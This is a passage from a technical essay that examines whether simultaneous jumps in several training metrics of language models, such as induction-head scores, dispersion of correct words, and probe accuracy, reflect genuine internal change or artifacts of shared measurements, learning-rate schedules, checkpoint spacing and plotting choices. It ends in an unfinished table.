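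covariance = Σₐ Σ_b *w*ₐ *u*_b cov(ℓₐ, ℓ_b)

where *a* and *b* run over all the tokens. Tokens that both metrics use contribute through the terms with *a* = *b*. All the other terms depend on how far the losses on different tokens move together, and in a language model they do so a great deal.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour: how common a word is, how probable it is after the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. If a description of this kind held at every checkpoint, the loss on token *a* would be roughly

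ℓₐ(*t*) ≈ *b*₀(*t*) + *b*₁(*t*) *f*ₐ + *b*₂(*t*) *g*ₐ + *b*₃(*t*) *s*ₐ

where *f*ₐ, *g*ₐ and *s*ₐ are the three quantities for that token and only the *b*'s change during training. Every linear metric would then be a mixture of the same four curves, and after four suitably different metrics a fifth would add nothing. But 98% is the highest figure, and copying from earlier in the passage is not one of the three quantities. Much of what changed in the induction-head window could lie in the part they leave unexplained.

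Linear metrics can still rule out different explanations. If the loss on every token falls by 0.1 nats, the average loss falls by 0.1 but the in-context learning score stays the same, because the change cancels in the subtraction. A jump in the score therefore rules out a uniform improvement as the explanation, which the average alone cannot do. The principal-component plot adds less, because PCA weights the losses to capture as much movement as possible. When the other two metrics show a large change in many losses, the plot will nearly always show it too.

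The prefix-matching score comes from a different measurement:

prefix-matching score = average over positions *i* of *A*(*i*, *n*(*i*))

Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and *n*(*i*) is the position just after the previous occurrence of the current token. The inputs are repeated sequences of random tokens, not the 10,000 passages, and Olsson and colleagues averaged each score over 10 examples. An error in this test need not affect the losses. They mistakenly left a start-of-sequence marker out of the test for copying, which gave some heads anomalously low scores but could not have affected the losses on the passages.

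They also computed a check that relies mainly on the weights. For each head, they added up the eigenvalues of a combined weight matrix to estimate how strongly the head uses the output of earlier previous-token heads when matching tokens. In small attention-only models, this estimate correlated well with the prefix-matching score. The check still depends partly on attention, because they identified the previous-token heads by measuring attention on an example text.

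The four signals thus amount to roughly two measurements, one of the model's outputs and one of its attention, with the weight matrix as a partial third. The first two are computed largely separately, but an outside event that changed the weights would affect both.

### Hong and Hong's synchronized metrics

Hong and Hong make the strongest claim for independence, writing that the collective change in their metrics "rules out metric artifacts". Their model has eight layers and 3.6 million parameters, and takes up to 128 characters of input at a time. They trained it with five seeds, for 600 epochs each, on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split the text into words, and sorted the words into correct and incorrect.

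Two of the metrics describe how evenly the correct and incorrect words are spread. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and did the same for the incorrect words. The index of dispersion is

*D* = variance of the counts / mean of the counts

Hong and Hong compare *D* with its value for the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate and has *D* = 1. They interpret a value below 1 as a sign of evenly spaced words. Early in training, correct words had *D* near 1 and incorrect words had *D* well below 1. By the end, the two values had swapped, and Hong and Hong treat this "dispersion flip" as the main signature of the transition.

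The same flip can occur without any reorganization, as a short calculation shows that uses the paper's definitions but is not in the paper. Suppose each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others.

1. The number of correct words in a window has a binomial distribution, with mean 21*p* and variance 21*p*(1 − *p*). Its dispersion is 1 − *p*.
2. Every word is either correct or incorrect, so the number of incorrect words is 21 minus the number of correct ones. Its variance is the same, its mean is 21(1 − *p*), and its dispersion is *p*.
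3. As *p* rises from near 0 to near 1, the dispersion of correct words falls from near 1 to near 0, and that of incorrect words does the reverse.

The Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline because a window of 21 words cannot contain more than 21 correct ones. Values below 1 therefore appear even when the correct words are not regularly spaced.

The other metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Hong and Hong call it an independent measure. When the counts are roughly bell-shaped, though, it depends almost entirely on *D*:

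KL ≈ ½(*D* − 1 − ln *D*)

The table gives exact values for windows of 21 words with independent errors.

| Fraction correct, *p* | *D*, correct words | *D*, incorrect words | KL, correct words | KL, incorrect words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

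Hong and Hong report that the divergence rose for correct words and fell towards zero for incorrect words. They present this "duality" as converging evidence, but a rise in *p* produces all four curves.

Part of the result holds even if errors are not independent. The two counts add up to 21 in every window, so their variances are equal. The ratio of the two dispersions is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is now the overall fraction of correct words. Once we know *p* and one dispersion, the other adds no information.

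Two reported features do not follow from a rising *p*. Around epochs 230 to 250, the dispersion of correct words briefly returned to about 1 before settling below it. With independent errors, this would require *p* to fall back almost to zero. The divergence for correct words also peaked at that point, whereas its value in the table is near zero when *D* is near 1. Together these suggest that the words in a window were not independent, for instance because correct words came in clusters. This is plausible because the model generated text by greedy decoding, with each character depending only on the previous 128. If any stretch of 128 characters recurs, the text loops from then on. Words in a loop are far from independent, and a small change in the model could replace one loop with another and move every metric at once. The five seeds make it less likely that the result is an accident of this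 kind in a single run, but they do not show that the metrics have independent errors.

The value of *p* also doesn't show which words the model produces. It therefore can't explain why the average length of correct words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, why "you" replaced "y" and "yo", or why the number of distinct incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. Hong and Hong take this peak to mean that the model made more errors for a while, as though it had to cross a barrier between two states. But they counted distinct incorrect words, not total errors. A model that writes "th" many times makes many errors but adds only one word to that count. If errors become fewer but more varied, the number of distinct ones can rise and then fall while the total falls throughout.

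The timing is also less exact than the claim requires. Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230 to 250, but they describe the counts at step 300 as "approaching transition", with correct words still near the Poisson baseline. They also say the word frequencies at step 350 match the synchronized changes precisely.

### One smooth variable and several jumps

Hong and Hong's metrics are a special case of a more general problem. Suppose that some internal quantity *z* grows smoothly during training, and that each metric is an S-shaped function of it:

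*m*ₖ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−*s*ₖ(*z*(*t*) − *θ*ₖ)])

The metric is halfway up its range when *z* reaches the threshold *θ*ₖ, and *s*ₖ sets how steep the curve is. If *z* grows at a steady rate *c*, the metric goes from 10% to 90% of its range in about 4.4/(*s*ₖ*c*) steps. Metrics with thresholds close to each other jump at about the same time.

In the following example, *z* increases by 1 every 1,000 steps. The thresholds for metrics A, B and C are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.2, and the steepness values are 8, 10 and 6.

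| Step | *z* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4,500 | 4.5 | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 69% | 50% | 23% |
| 5,500 | 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| 6,000 | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

All three metrics are continuous, and all three jump within about 1,000 steps of a 10,000-step run, but nothing inside the network changed abruptly.

This explanation needs a reason for the thresholds to be close. If three thresholds fell at random between 0 and 10, the chance of all three lying within 0.3 of each other would be about 0.3%. Sometimes the thresholds are close because of how researchers build the metrics. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and *z* is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the wrong one's. The probability of the right answer passes one half when *z* passes zero. Greedy decoding switches to the right answer at the same point, and every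 statistic of the generated text that depends on that choice changes there too.

If the S-shape is known, researchers can check whether *z* was smooth. For the formula above,

ln[*m*ₖ / (1 − *m*ₖ)] = *s*ₖ(*z* − *θ*ₖ)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the metric. For metric A, it rises by 4 between successive steps in the table, from −7.2 at the first to 8.8 at the fifth. If *z* had sped up, the log-odds of all three metrics would change slope at the same step. Checking this requires precise measurements near 0% and 100%, where most of the information is, and distinguishing 0.07% from zero takes thousands of test questions. The check also depends on the assumed shape, since a different S-curve would imply a different history for *z*.

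A network can reorganize even if *z* changes smoothly. For example, *z* could be the strength of a new circuit, as in the small transformers where three subcircuits developed gradually but the loss fell suddenly. The network would then have switched to a different computation, but gradually rather than abruptly.

### Output confidence as the hidden variable

There is also a candidate for *z* that involves no new computation. A language model gives each possible next token a score *u*, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. An overall scale β, which researchers call the inverse temperature, controls how confident the result is:

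P(token *c*) = exp(β*u*_c) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ)

Raising β makes the model more confident without changing the order in which it ranks the tokens. The loss on the correct token *c* changes at the rate

dℓ/dβ = (average score, weighted by probability) − *u*_c

The loss therefore falls when the correct token scores above this average and rises when it scores below. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, doubling β from 1 to 2 has these effects:

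| Rank of the correct token | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.26 |
| Second | 1.41 | 2.14 | +0.74 |
| Third | 2.41 | 4.14 | +1.74 |

Some losses fall while others rise, which can look as if a specific new mechanism has appeared. The average loss, the in-context learning score and the principal-component scores would also change. The in-context learning score would probably rise while the model is underconfident, because the correct token tends to rank higher late in a passage than early.

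Scaling the output scores does not affect attention, but attention also uses a softmax, so growth in the weights throughout the network could sharpen both attention and the output distribution. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions and scores the right one 3 higher than the others, which all score the same. The right position gets 17% of the attention. If the scale doubles, its lead grows to 6 and it gets 80%. A smooth increase in scale could therefore produce a steep rise in the prefix-matching score as well as steep changes in the losses. It could not create the head's initial preference for the right position, which in a standard transformer comes from a previous-token head.

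A change in confidence is a poor explanation for the whole induction-head transition. An ordinary model repeated random sequences far more accurately than one trained without the reward for copying. Accuracy depends on which token ranks first, and rescaling the logits doesn't change that ranking, so it could not produce the difference. For the same reason, it cannot explain changes in text generated by greedy decoding, which is the default setting in Hong and Hong.

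For other coincidences, researchers can use the saved outputs to test for a change in confidence. At each checkpoint, they find the scale factor that minimizes average loss on separate text, multiply all the output scores by it, and recompute the metrics. If the jumps disappear, a change in confidence was enough to cause them. If they remain, the relative scores of the tokens must have changed too.

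### What a second metric adds

Once one metric has jumped, the value of a jump in a second is

P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *H*) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not *H*)

A value of 1 means that the second jump adds no evidence. In the earlier example with a bug in the evaluation code, the value was about 0.98, compared with 8 for independent errors. Researchers usually cannot calculate these probabilities for a real network. Stegenga and Menon make the same point about experiments in general, and add that even full conditional independence guarantees only some increase in support, which may not be decisive. Researchers can still ask which explanations of the first jump the second would rule out. The pairs below are ordered roughly from least to most added evidence.

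| Pair of metrics | What they share | What the second helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of correct and of incorrect words | The same counts | Nothing, once *p* is known |
| Average loss and first principal-component score | Token losses, often with weights of the same sign | Very little |
| Average loss and in-context learning score | Outputs on the same passages | An equal fall in every loss |
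| Losses on two unrelated collections of text | The model's outputs and confidence | A quirk of one collection |
| Attention score and probe accuracy on the same inputs | Activations | A change in how one head reads the activations |
| Loss on ordinary text and attention on random sequences | The weights | A quirk of the text, or a change confined to the output scores |
| Loss and a composition score | The weights | A quirk of the inputs, or a change of scale |

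The last pair ranks highest because a composition score can be computed without input text. The score is also normalized by the norms of the two weight matrices, so multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change the score.

Probes and attention scores look more separate than they are. If *h*ᵢ is the activation at position *i*, a linear probe computes *w* · *h*ᵢ plus a constant, and an attention head scores the match between positions *i* and *j* as

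(*Q h*ᵢ) · (*K h*ⱼ)

where *Q* and *K* are weight matrices. Both read the same activations. If an earlier layer starts to write the previous token's identity into *h*ⱼ, a probe for that property and the prefix-matching score can both jump. That would be one change observed twice, although the probe does help to show where the change began. If the probe reads activations from a later layer, the head's own output may raise its accuracy, and one jump then causes the other.

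A probe adds independent evidence when the suspected cause of a jump is a change in the scale of the activations. Researchers train a new probe at each checkpoint, so its weights can adjust to larger or smaller activations. The attention score multiplies two activations together, so if nothing rescaled them first, doubling every activation would quadruple the correct position's lead over the others, but it would not change the information available to the probe.

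When less closely related metrics jump together, an outside event becomes a more plausible explanation. For example, a probe for whether a noun is plural shares little with a prefix-matching score, so a common circuit is unlikely to move both. No pair in the table can rule out an outside event, because a cut in the learning rate changes the weights that all the metrics depend on.

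## Outside causes and sampling choices that line jumps up

Outside events that can move several metrics at once are either planned changes to training, such as a new learning rate, or faults. Jumps that happened at different times can also look simultaneous because of how often researchers save checkpoints or how they draw the curves.

### Learning rate and batch size

A cut in the learning rate can lower the loss simply by reducing random movement in the weights. Each step uses a small batch of text, so it moves the weights partly in a useful direction and partly at random. Take a single weight *w* whose best value is zero, with a loss of ½*hw*². Each step replaces *w* with

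*w* − η(*hw* + ξ)

where η is the learning rate and ξ is a random error with variance σ². The weight never settles at zero but hovers around it, which keeps the loss about ησ²/4 above its minimum on average (when η*h* is small). Dividing η by ten removes 90% of this excess. The excess shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(2η*h*) steps, which is 50 steps if *h* is 10 and the new learning rate is 0.001. A larger batch has a similar effect, because averaging over *k* times as many passages divides σ² by *k*.

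In both cases the weight still fluctuates around the same value, but within a narrower range. In a full network, this could shift token losses, probe accuracy and attention statistics within the same few hundred steps.

Slow learning-rate decay can also make metrics move together. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, tracked how long groups of weights in image classifiers kept moving in the same direction. Between epochs 5 and 40, the share of groups passing one test of persistence fell from 18.4% to 0.9%, and the share passing another fell from 49.0% to 6.1%. The learning rate was falling over the same period, and they note that they did not isolate its effect.

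Most runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its maximum. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) gives an example of a warm-up bringing two transitions together in language models that generate text by gradually repairing a corrupted version of it. The study measures when a model learns which tokens can occur in a context and when it learns which of them are more common. Adding a 384-step warm-up delayed the first to 187 million training tokens. The model learned which token was most common at almost the same time, at 192 million, but did not learn to rank pairs of tokens by frequency until 256 million. This check used one seed, so part of the shift may be chance.

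Repeating a run with more seeds does not solve this problem if every repeat follows the same schedule. Hong and Hong found a change around steps 230 to 250 in all five of their runs, but a change in the training schedule at that point would also have appeared in all five. A better check is to start two copies from a checkpoint before the jump and make the scheduled change in only one. If the metrics jump only in that copy, the schedule is part of the cause.

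Chen and colleagues considered whether unusually long steps had produced the jumps in BERT. Their warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the steep fall in the loss, and the learning rate then declined linearly. Their plots against weight movement instead of step count were a further check. For the horizontal axis they tried the overall size of the weights, their distance from the starting weights, and the length of the path they had travelled,

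Σ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ₋₁‖

which they approximated by adding up the distances between saved checkpoints. If long steps had merely compressed the learning into a short time, the curves should have become gradual on the new axes. They stayed abrupt.

Plotting the loss against path length cannot detect the effect of a learning-rate cut, because a cut shortens the steps while lowering the loss, so the fall would look even steeper. Chen and colleagues also saw a bend in the loss during warm-up, near step 6,000, in models penalized for syntactic attention. Their ordinary models had the same warm-up but had their main drop in loss much later, so the warm-up alone does not explain the bend.

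### The schedule in the induction-head study

Olsson and colleagues write that their transition does not appear to correspond to a scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. But they also report that the warm-up in their small models covers the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the transition in those models runs from about 1 to 3 billion, so the learning rate was still rising for the first quarter of the transition and then stopped. The two statements are compatible only if "scheduled change" means a sudden one.

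| Outside change | When | Window of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, small models | First 1.5 billion tokens | 1 to 3 billion |
| Cut in weight decay, small models | About 5 billion tokens | 1 to 3 billion |
| More tokens per step, 24- and 40-layer models | Some time after 2.15 billion tokens | 2.5 to 5 billion |

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Reducing it lets them grow, which can make both the output distributions and the attention patterns more sharply peaked. In the small models, the reduction made every model's loss curve deviate slightly at exactly the same point. The reduction came too late to explain the transition, but it shows how an outside cause can change a metric in several models at once.

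The change in tokens per step is closer to the window. It affected the two largest models, with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and may have occurred just before or during their transition. The four smaller full-scale models went through the transition with no change in tokens per step, so the transition did not require a larger batch.

Models trained with the same warm-up behaved differently, which is evidence that the warm-up doesn't fully explain the transition. One-layer models had the same schedule but no transition. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition earlier than its control, although Olsson and colleagues trained the two in the same way. The schedule alone therefore doesn't determine whether or when the transition happens, but it could still affect how abrupt the transition is and how closely the four signals coincide. Training the same small model twice,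 with warm-ups that end at 0.3 billion and 4 billion tokens, could test this.

### Data order, data mixture and faulty runs

Olsson and colleagues used the same passages in the same order for every model they trained on a given dataset, so their 34 models cover only three data orders: one for the small and smeared-key models, one for the full-scale models, and one for the models trained on books. An unusual stretch of text could make many of them change together, which would look like replication. The models trained on books make this unlikely, because they went through the transition in the same way on different text. Without a second dataset, retraining on a shuffled copy of the first is enough to check whether a jump follows particular passages.

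A deliberate switch in the data mixture is a larger disturbance. If a developer adds a large amount of code halfway through a run, the in-context learning score and prefix matching might both rise soon afterwards, because code often repeats names and copying helps the model predict them. Wang and Murfet's experiments support this mechanism, since giving repeated patterns more weight made induction heads form earlier.

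The loss on the training batches can also jump simply because the new text is easier or harder to predict. Measuring the loss on a fixed set of passages removes this effect. To test whether the switch caused the other jumps, researchers can keep training a second copy of the model on the old mixture.

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, often after a few very large updates and usually followed by recovery. Several metrics may worsen and recover together, and the recovery can look like the model learning a new ability. Recording the size of every update helps, as does checking whether the metrics end up better than before the spike. Training a second copy of the model without the batches just before the spike shows whether the later improvement depended on the spike.

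Chen and colleagues analysed only the first 300,000 steps of their million-step runs because training became numerically unstable for some seeds after that. They also acknowledge that poor settings and unstable optimization can cause abrupt transitions, and that the ones they observed might disappear with a better architecture and optimizer.

Faults can also enter after training. Wang and colleagues found that the public checkpoint for step 116,000 of Pythia-1B contains the wrong weights, apparently from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly identical. Anyone plotting several metrics would probably see them all jump at step 116,000 and jump back at the next checkpoint. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints reveals the fault. The published loss record for Pythia-410M also joins two runs at step 35,000. Their losses differ by up to 0.019 where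 they overlap, so a jump of that size at the join is not evidence of a change in the network.

### Changes during Pythia's warm-up

Researchers often use the Pythia models to study training because their checkpoints are public. Each model has 154, saved at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens. The warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, or about 3.0 billion tokens, so the closely spaced early checkpoints all fall within it.

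Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, reports a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model. The index measures how sharply information becomes available from one layer to the next. At each layer, Rahbar trained linear probes for properties such as grammatical acceptability, then fitted an S-curve to their accuracy:

accuracy at layer *l* = *y*ₘᵢₙ + (*y*ₘₐₓ − *y*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 + exp[−β(*l* − *l*₀)])

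Here *y*ₘᵢₙ and *y*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest levels of the curve, and *l*₀ is the layer at its midpoint. The index is the steepness, β. Because β grows without limit as the curve approaches vertical, Rahbar capped it at 300.

Rahbar computed the index at 19 of the 154 checkpoints and applied PELT, an algorithm for detecting points where a series changes. The average was 39.57 before step 256 and 66.02 from then on, an increase of 67%. But the value at step 1,000 was close to 300, and Rahbar considers it a likely artifact of fitting noisy curves, since each probe at these checkpoints used only 200 sentences. That value accounts for the increase, because without it the other nine checkpoints in the later group have an average of about 40, nearly the same as before step 256.

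The algorithm could not put the outlier in its own segment, because Rahbar required at least three checkpoints per segment. From step 4,000 onwards the index was mostly between 10 and 30, lower than at the start. Rahbar found no change point in Pythia-1.4B, which had the same warm-up. However, that model's index swung from near zero to as much as 291 and back, so the lack of a change point is not informative either.

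Song and colleagues report a jump at almost the same time in Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states that behaved as in a trained network jumped, and so did a fitted coefficient they call inertia. These are neighbouring public checkpoints, so "simultaneously" means only that both changes happened within the same 256 steps. A third quantity, the rate at which differences shrink across layers, became positive without a jump. To reduce the error in this rate, they fitted it to several checkpoints at once, which would also blur any jump.

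The warm-up makes changes in this period look more abrupt. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero and the length of each step is proportional to it, the total length of the first *t* steps is proportional to *t*² instead of *t*. One can express the movement between checkpoints as an equivalent number of steps at the full learning rate, ignoring the slow decay after the warm-up.

| Interval between checkpoints | Equivalent steps at the full rate |
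|---|---|
| 128 to 256 | 17 |
| 256 to 512 | 69 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 258 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 935 |

The interval from 256 to 512 contains three times as much movement as all the training before it. Because ln *t*² = 2 ln *t*, a metric that depends only on the total movement looks twice as steep on a logarithmic axis as it would at a constant learning rate.

A change during the warm-up can still be a reorganization, and it is still useful to know if it came before another change in the same run. But its timing and sharpness depend on the schedule as well as the network, so they are weak evidence that the network changed abruptly on its own. The same limitation applies to induction heads in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues saw most of them emerge soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 950), and the warm-up lasts until step 1,430.

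Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their analysis at step 7,000, so that even the earlier checkpoints used in the analysis came after the warm-up. Starting this late is a good rule for studying later training, but it excludes the period when many known transitions occur. Researchers need new runs with different warm-ups to study those transitions.

### Checkpoint spacing

The full-scale models in the induction-head study have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, and the step number doubles from one to the next. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, so if the number of tokens per step is constant, the next two checkpoints are at 4.29 and 8.59 billion. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore contains only the checkpoint at 4.29 billion. With this spacing, any window that ends at twice its starting token count contains exactly one checkpoint.

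The checkpoints for the two largest models may be even further apart. If the number of tokens per step had doubled immediately after step 2,048, the next checkpoint would have been at 6.4 billion tokens, and there would have been no checkpoints in the window.

With this spacing, two metrics that both change between the checkpoints at 2.15 and 4.29 billion tokens could have jumped 2 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that having so few checkpoints makes it harder to judge the shape of the curves. Their small models provide much better evidence of timing because they have 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps (about 50 million tokens), so roughly 40 fall within the transition.

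Widely spaced checkpoints can make separate jumps look simultaneous, as BERT shows. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, the attention heads changed before grammatical accuracy did. In five runs from MultiBERTs, a public collection of BERT models, the rise in the attachment score, the steep fall in the loss and apparently the rise in grammatical accuracy all came within the first 20,000 steps. These results are consistent with the jumps happening in sequence, but the saved checkpoints are too far apart to show their timing.

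The same concern applies to Chen and colleagues' own data. They say that sparser checkpoints later in training may explain why ordinary BERT seemed to improve on text fragments of every length at once.

Formulas for dating jumps do not recover the detail lost between checkpoints. Chen and colleagues estimate missing values from the available checkpoints. If the gaps are filled with straight lines, the sharpest bend in the curve always falls on a checkpoint, so two jumps between the same pair of checkpoints can easily receive the same date.

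The direct remedy is to restart training from the last checkpoint before the window, with the same data order and optimizer state, and save more often. If closely spaced checkpoints already exist, removing most of them shows how much wider spacing could make separate changes appear simultaneous. For example, one could keep only the checkpoints at doubling intervals from the 200 saved for a small induction-head model, then date the four changes again. If changes that were clearly separate now share a date, a shared date in the large models is weak evidence that the changes happened together.

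### Axes, smoothing and averages

A logarithmic axis can give a jump-like shape to a curve that never speeds up. Suppose a metric follows

*m*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/τ)

It improves fastest at the very beginning and slows down from then on. Its slope on a logarithmic axis is

d*m*/d(ln *t*) = (*t*/τ) exp(−*t*/τ)

which is largest at *t* = τ. The curve therefore looks flat at first, rises steeply around step τ and levels off. Two metrics with similar values of τ will appear to jump together, even though neither accelerated at any point.

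If a metric rises at a constant rate to the end of training, half of its total rise falls in the last interval of a logarithmic axis with doubling intervals. Several such metrics will all seem to take off near the right-hand edge of the plot. Plotting the same data on a linear axis reveals both this effect and the previous one. Change-point methods that use only the order of the checkpoints can have the same problem. In Rahbar's list, step 256 is the middle one of 19 checkpoints, although it comes only 0.2% of the way through training.

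Smoothing spreads a jump over the width of the smoothing window. If two jumps are 800 steps apart and each curve is a moving average over 2,000 steps, the two rises overlap for 1,200 steps. A trailing average, which uses only the current and earlier values, also delays the midpoint of a jump by half its window. Smoothing one metric more than another can therefore make separate jumps look simultaneous or simultaneous jumps look separate. A plot of smoothed metrics should also show the unsmoothed values.

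Averaging over seeds can make metrics appear to jump at the same time even when they don't in any single run. In an invented example, each metric makes one jump of the same size in every run.

| Seed | Step at which metric A jumps | Step at which metric B jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | 28,000 | 20,000 |

Both average curves rise by a third of their total increase at steps 20,000, 24,000 and 28,000, so they are identical. But in two of the three runs, the two metrics jump 8,000 steps apart, and the order in one run is the reverse of the order in the other. Chen and colleagues plot their three ordinary BERT runs separately, so averaging cannot explain the sequence they report.

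A metric can also jump because its baseline moved. Wang and colleagues measured the error in predicting the next movement of groups of attention weights in Pythia-70M from recent updates. They counted a group as predictable if its error was below a threshold, set at the 5th percentile of errors for randomly assigned groups. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of predictable groups fell from 51 to 3. The median error of the real groups hardly changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952, but the threshold fell from 0.994 to 0.720.

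Their analysis of a later checkpoint suggests why. About 1% of the weights were making large, coordinated movements across attention heads, and these dominated the random groups. The updates had probably changed somehow, but the original groups had not become less predictable. Plotting the measurement and its baseline as separate curves makes this kind of jump easy to recognize.

### Metrics and windows chosen afterwards

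Researchers often choose the window after seeing at least one of the curves. Olsson and colleagues placed theirs where the in-context learning score changed fastest. This choice guarantees that the score's jump falls in the window, so only the other metrics can provide evidence that the jumps coincide.

Before the study, Rahbar registered the hypothesis that the index would jump when induction heads formed, which Rahbar places at about step 2,000, and would then keep rising. The reported change came at step 256 in one of the two models, and the index later fell. Rahbar calls the hypothesis partially confirmed for the smaller model and suggests that step 256 marks an earlier phase of learning. That suggestion is a new hypothesis, and testing it requires new data. Because the original prediction was registered, readers can tell that the index did not jump at the expected time.

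With several runs, researchers can use some to choose the metrics, window and smoothing, then apply those choices unchanged to the rest. The two sets should differ in schedule and data order as well as seed, because otherwise the same outside event could make the metrics jump together in both.

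## Controlled experiments on small models with known mechanisms

Researchers can avoid many of these outside causes by training small models on artificial tasks. They write the rule that generates the data, so they know which computations can solve the task and can measure each part of a circuit directly. Several of the experiments below also kept the learning rate constant, so a schedule change cannot explain their jumps. Such experiments can test whether a mechanism changed when several metrics jumped together, and whether the metrics always jump when a mechanism changes.

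### Copying a label from the context

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a classifier. Each input contained eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item. The network had to give the target's label, which was one of 32. It could memorize a label for every class, or it could find a matching item and copy its label, since at least one of the eight items belonged to the target's class. Reddy measured copying on classes absent from training.

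An induction circuit can do the copying: each label stores the item before it, and the target attends to the label whose stored item matches. Reddy tracked accuracy on new classes together with four other quantities:

- the attention from each token to the previous one in the first layer
- the attention from the target to the correct label in the second layer
- the total attention from the target to all eight labels in the second layer
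- the probability that the network names a label that occurs in the input

Accuracy rose slowly at first, while the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the input at random, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The target's total attention to the labels grew over the same period. Accuracy then jumped at the same point as attention to the previous token and to the correct label. All six seeds showed nearly the same pattern. Reddy aligned the runs at the step where accuracy passed 50%, which preserves the delays between metrics within each run.

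Reddy tested whether the induction circuit was enough to produce the jump by replacing the two attention layers with a version that has only three trainable parameters. One sets how strongly each token attends to the previous one (β), another how strongly the target attends to a label whose stored item matches it (α), and the third how strongly the target attends to labels in general. Training this version with the classifier produced the same abrupt rise in accuracy and in both parts of the circuit. The rise remained when Reddy fixed the third parameter at zero, so general attention to the labels does not trigger it.

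The slow phase improved accuracy only a little, but it does seem to have made the later jump much more reliable. When Reddy used only eight labels and put each one in every input once, naming a label from the input was no better than guessing. Only two of the six seeds then learned to copy, and the other four settled slowly on a worse solution.

### Why a product of small weights stays flat and then rises

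The parts of an induction circuit are useful only in combination, and the simplest model of this is a product of two weights. Suppose that *a* is the strength with which one head stores the previous token, *b* is the strength with which a later head uses what it stored, and the loss is

½(1 − *ab*)²

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the slope:

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

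d*b*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

The rate for *a* contains *b* and the rate for *b* contains *a*. While both are small, improving either one hardly lowers the loss, so both grow slowly. As each grows, it speeds up the other. Near the end, 1 − *ab* approaches zero and both stop. If they start equal, their product *u* follows

d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(1 − *u*)

which is an S-curve. The table shows the result when both start at 0.01.

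| Time | *a* (and *b*) | *ab* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

An attention statistic that measures *a* and a loss that depends on *ab* both change mostly between times 3 and 5. The attention statistic changes slightly earlier. By time 3 it has covered a fifth of its range, while the loss has fallen by only 8%. Starting both weights at 0.001 would lengthen the plateau by 2.3 units of time, but the loss would then fall just as steeply. The length of a plateau can therefore depend on the starting weights even when the mechanism is the same.

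If *b* is fixed at 1 from the start, d*a*/d*t* becomes 1 − *a*, which is largest at the beginning, so the plateau disappears. The smeared-key models, which had part of the circuit built in, went through their transition sooner, consistent with this prediction.

In this example, the simultaneous jumps correctly indicate that a circuit has formed. They do not indicate that a separate event triggered the change, because the same two equations hold throughout. The weights do accelerate, unlike in cases where several steep metrics jump together because an underlying quantity is growing steadily. The log-odds check described earlier could fail to reveal this difference, because the log-odds of *ab* rise at a constant rate.

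Reddy's full explanation has three factors, one inside another. With *N* labels in the input, the attention to the previous token is

*p*₁ = *e*^β / (*e*^β + *N*)

and the attention from the target to the correct label is

*p*₂ = *e*^(α*p*₁) / (*e*^(α*p*₁) + 2*N*)

The loss then depends on *p*₂ and on ξ, which measures how well the classifier has learned to recognize the labels. Here are the values for *N* = 8 and 32 possible labels, calculated from Reddy's formulas with α and ξ both held at 10.

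| β | Attention to previous token | Attention to correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
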